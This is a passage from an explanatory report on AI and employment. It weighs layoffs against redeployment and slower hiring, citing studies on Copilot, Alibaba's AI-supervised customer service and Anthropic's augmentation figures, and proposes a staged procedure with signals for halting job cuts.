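The data end in June 2025, so they cover an assistant that completed code and answered questions, and miss the much more capable agents of 2026. They show that companies hired less, but they don't include profit or how much software the companies produced, so they can't show whether hiring less paid off. Managers may have been acting on what they expected of AI. Technical hiring across all the companies fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024 (the same figure by coincidence), and Raymond and Dillon attribute only 10% to 51% of that fall to Copilot, depending on their assumptions.

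### What people amplification requires

To follow Gartner's advice on people amplification, the software company would have to train its support staff to recognise the AI's mistakes, redesign their jobs around the requests the AI can't resolve, and decide who monitors the AI and when they step in. A week of training for all 200 people would cost about $320,000 in working time alone.

None of the trials described here compares this whole package with a layoff, but they do test parts of it. The most favourable result is for redesigning work. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, gave 515 startups access to AI models and technical training. A randomly chosen group also received case studies of how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practice, according to Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's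 *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*

Compared with the other group, the startups with the case studies found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They produced more with no change in their demand for labour. Both groups had the same AI and technical training, so the difference came from learning where to use AI.

These gains are a poor guide to what a large company can expect, because the programme lasted ten weeks and revenue can double easily when it starts near zero. The largest revenue gains also went to the top tenth of startups. Redesigning work can also mean replacing people. One startup in the trial used AI to do the work of a dispatcher, a scheduler, a bookkeeper and collections staff.

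Supervising AI is harder than it sounds. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 647 customer service workers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in August 2024. About half supervised an AI agent that handled simple chats, and they handled the rest themselves. The others handled every chat themselves.

The AI shortened the chats but substantially lowered customers' ratings of the ones it was allowed to handle. When the AI passed on a problem it couldn't solve, the workers kept up the quality of service. They did much worse when the system alerted them only after a customer had become frustrated, partly because they put in less effort. Workers earned the same for a simple chat whether or not they had to take it over, so they may have had little reason to step in early.

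The supervisors also gave more attention to the chats that only people could handle. Overall, service became faster without a material change in quality. Wang and colleagues conclude that early intervention is essential to maintain workers' effort, but that no way of organising the work is best in every respect. Employees who only supervised might serve the AI's customers better, but the work could wear them out and erode their skills.

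Who benefits from AI depends on how a company divides the work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a telemarketing trial in which a chatbot and 40 sales agents handled successive parts of the work. Skilled agents gained the most, whereas novices gain more from an assistant that advises them as they work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that workers were 24.3% faster when they used AI to help with a task, but 17.7% slower when they handed over the whole task and reviewed and debugged the result. Better agents have probably changed these figures since.

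### The figure of 79% augmentation

Black Enterprise cites a "recent study" in which nearly 79% of AI use was augmentation, which it describes as workers using AI to be more productive "instead of fully replacing jobs". It doesn't name the study. The most likely source is *The AI Skills Shift* (Jadhav and Danve, 2026), which reports 78.7% based on Anthropic's data about how people use its Claude models.

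The 78.7% figure for augmentation depends heavily on one category. Jadhav and Danve count "feedback loops", in which a user gives Claude a task and comments on the results as needed, as augmentation. These make up 32.5% of the total. Anthropic classifies them as automation (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025, *The Anthropic Economic Index report*), which would reduce augmentation to about 46%.

Anthropic (2026) classified 52% of conversations on its Claude.ai website in November 2025 as augmentation and 45% as automation. Among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, Appel and colleagues found automation in 77% of use in August 2025. That share had dropped sharply by February 2026, according to Anthropic's March 2026 report.

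Even a correct percentage would not measure how many jobs AI saves or replaces. Suppose 100 claims handlers use AI only as an assistant and become 15% more productive. All of their use is augmentation, but if the number of claims stays the same, their employer needs only 87 of them. Another insurer might use AI only to automate reminder letters that nobody sent before, which would eliminate no jobs.

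Many of the conversations aren't about work. In February 2026, 42% of those on Claude.ai were personal and another 12% were coursework, according to the March report. The data also don't show what happens after a conversation. As HR Dive notes, a request for a complete memo counts as automation even if the user then rewrites it.

The way people use AI is also changing quickly. Anthropic's June 2026 report found that the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code, its coding agent, took a single instruction. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) describes a similar shift among businesses. But Axios (2026) reported in July that a Google study of nearly 15 million interactions with Gemini still found mostly collaborative use.

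Asking workers about their tasks addresses the question a little more directly. Epoch AI found that, among employed people who use AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, 27% said it had replaced some of their existing tasks and 21% said they had started doing new ones because of it. These figures don't measure job losses, since a person can lose several tasks and keep the job.

### The case for cutting jobs

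A company pays severance once but saves the wages every year. This is a good argument for having fewer employees when there isn't enough work, but a weaker one for layoffs, because attrition eventually produces the same saving. In the example with 5% turnover, layoffs and attrition lead to the same payroll after two years. The layoff is worth $1.2 million more because it reduces payroll sooner.

That time can matter if competitors are also cutting costs. Suppose two payroll companies each employ 1,000 people at $80,000 and process 10 million payslips a year, so labour costs $8 per payslip. One uses AI to do the same work with 850 people, at $6.80 per payslip. The other keeps all 1,000 people and must process 11.8 million payslips to reach the same cost. If it can't find customers for the extra 1.8 million, it spends $12 million a year more than its rival and may eventually lose business.

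Startups may put more pressure on established companies, because they can design their work around AI and never hire the staff an older competitor would have to lay off. An employer that waits until it is losing money may have to lay off more people and have less to spend on severance. A prompt layoff can be the better choice when demand is flat, few employees leave on their own and the AI has proved reliable.

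### The costs of slower hiring

Slower hiring spares current employees but hurts people looking for their first job. Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot reduced the share of junior technical hires who went into coding-heavy roles from 72% to 52%. Some of the people who missed out may have found other technical work or joined smaller companies, but Raymond and Dillon did not track them. In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, early-career workers were the most worried about losing their jobs.

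Current employees can also be worse off, because fewer openings elsewhere make it harder for them to move to a better job or negotiate a raise.

Hiring fewer juniors may later leave the employer short of senior staff. If a company needs ten new senior engineers a year, and one junior in five eventually becomes one, it has to hire 50 juniors a year. If it hires 40% fewer, it will eventually be four senior engineers short every year. In Raymond and Dillon's data, experienced software engineers had finished their first degree an average of 8.7 years earlier and juniors 4.8 years earlier, so the shortage might take about four years to appear.

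The company could hire senior engineers from competitors, but only if those competitors keep training juniors. Each company saves money by leaving the training to others, but if they all do so, they all face a shortage of senior engineers. The shortage may never come if AI becomes able to do senior work, or if it helps juniors learn faster. A company that stops hiring juniors is relying heavily on one of these two developments.

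### A staged procedure

A company can start with the choices that are easiest to reverse and decide the rest later. The software company with 200 support staff could proceed as follows.

1. **Set a baseline.** Elena Magrini, the Lightcast economist, told Human Resources Director that companies should start with a business problem rather than with what they can automate. Here the problem might be that customers wait too long. For three months, the company records waiting times, staff time per request, repeat contacts, customer ratings and resignations. It also writes down the conditions under which it would cut jobs.

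2. **Deploy the AI without cutting anyone.** After a trial on copies of real requests, half of the teams, chosen by lot, start using it. Staff know who supervises it and when to take over.

3. **Measure for six months, including the busiest period.** The company compares the teams with and without AI and subtracts the time spent checking and correcting its work from the time it saves. Counting how often people use AI is a poor substitute, since employees can inflate the number. Human Resources Director mentions Amazon workers who gamed an internal leaderboard of AI use.

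4. **Redeploy people and slow hiring.** Once the AI has proved itself, all the teams use it. Managers look for work that is worth at least what it costs, such as a backlog of complex requests, and offer it to staff with time to spare. The company stops filling most vacancies but keeps hiring enough juniors to meet its future need for senior staff.

5. **Cut jobs only past the threshold.** A reasonable threshold is that the surplus has lasted six months, quality is no worse than the baseline, managers have run out of useful work to offer, and waiting for attrition would cost more than twice as much as severance. The factor of two leaves room for rehiring and damage to morale.

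Suppose that after a year of slower hiring, AI has freed 50 of the 200 posts, and eight of the people in them have moved to other useful work. With 15% turnover, attrition has removed another 30 posts, leaving a surplus of 12. Waiting for turnover to remove those 12 would take about five months and cost $16,000 per post, less than the $20,000 in severance, so the company shouldn't lay anyone off. With 5% turnover, attrition has removed only ten posts, leaving a surplus of 32. Waiting would take over three years and cost $128,000 per post, so a layoff would easily meet the cost condition.

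### Signs that should halt the reductions

The company should also decide in advance what would make it stop. The levels below are examples for the support department, and each company would have to set its own.

| Sign | Level that halts further reductions |
|---|---|
| Customers contact the company again about the same problem | 2 percentage points above the baseline for a month |
| Customers give lower ratings to requests that AI handled | 0.3 points below the baseline on a five-point scale |
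| Staff spend more time checking and correcting the AI | More than half of the time it saves |
| Requests pile up | A backlog of over three days for two weeks |
| More people resign | A quarter above the usual rate for three months |
| AI makes a serious mistake | Any single error that costs over $50,000 |

Ratings for requests the AI handles need to be checked separately because the overall average can hide a drop. If AI handles a tenth of the requests and their ratings fall by half a point, the average falls by only 0.05 points. Andy Challenger also recommends short employee surveys, which may show that staff are struggling before they start to resign.

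If any of these signs appears, the company should stop layoffs, fill vacancies in the affected teams and have people handle the failing type of request until it finds the cause. Someone other than the manager who promised the savings should make that decision.
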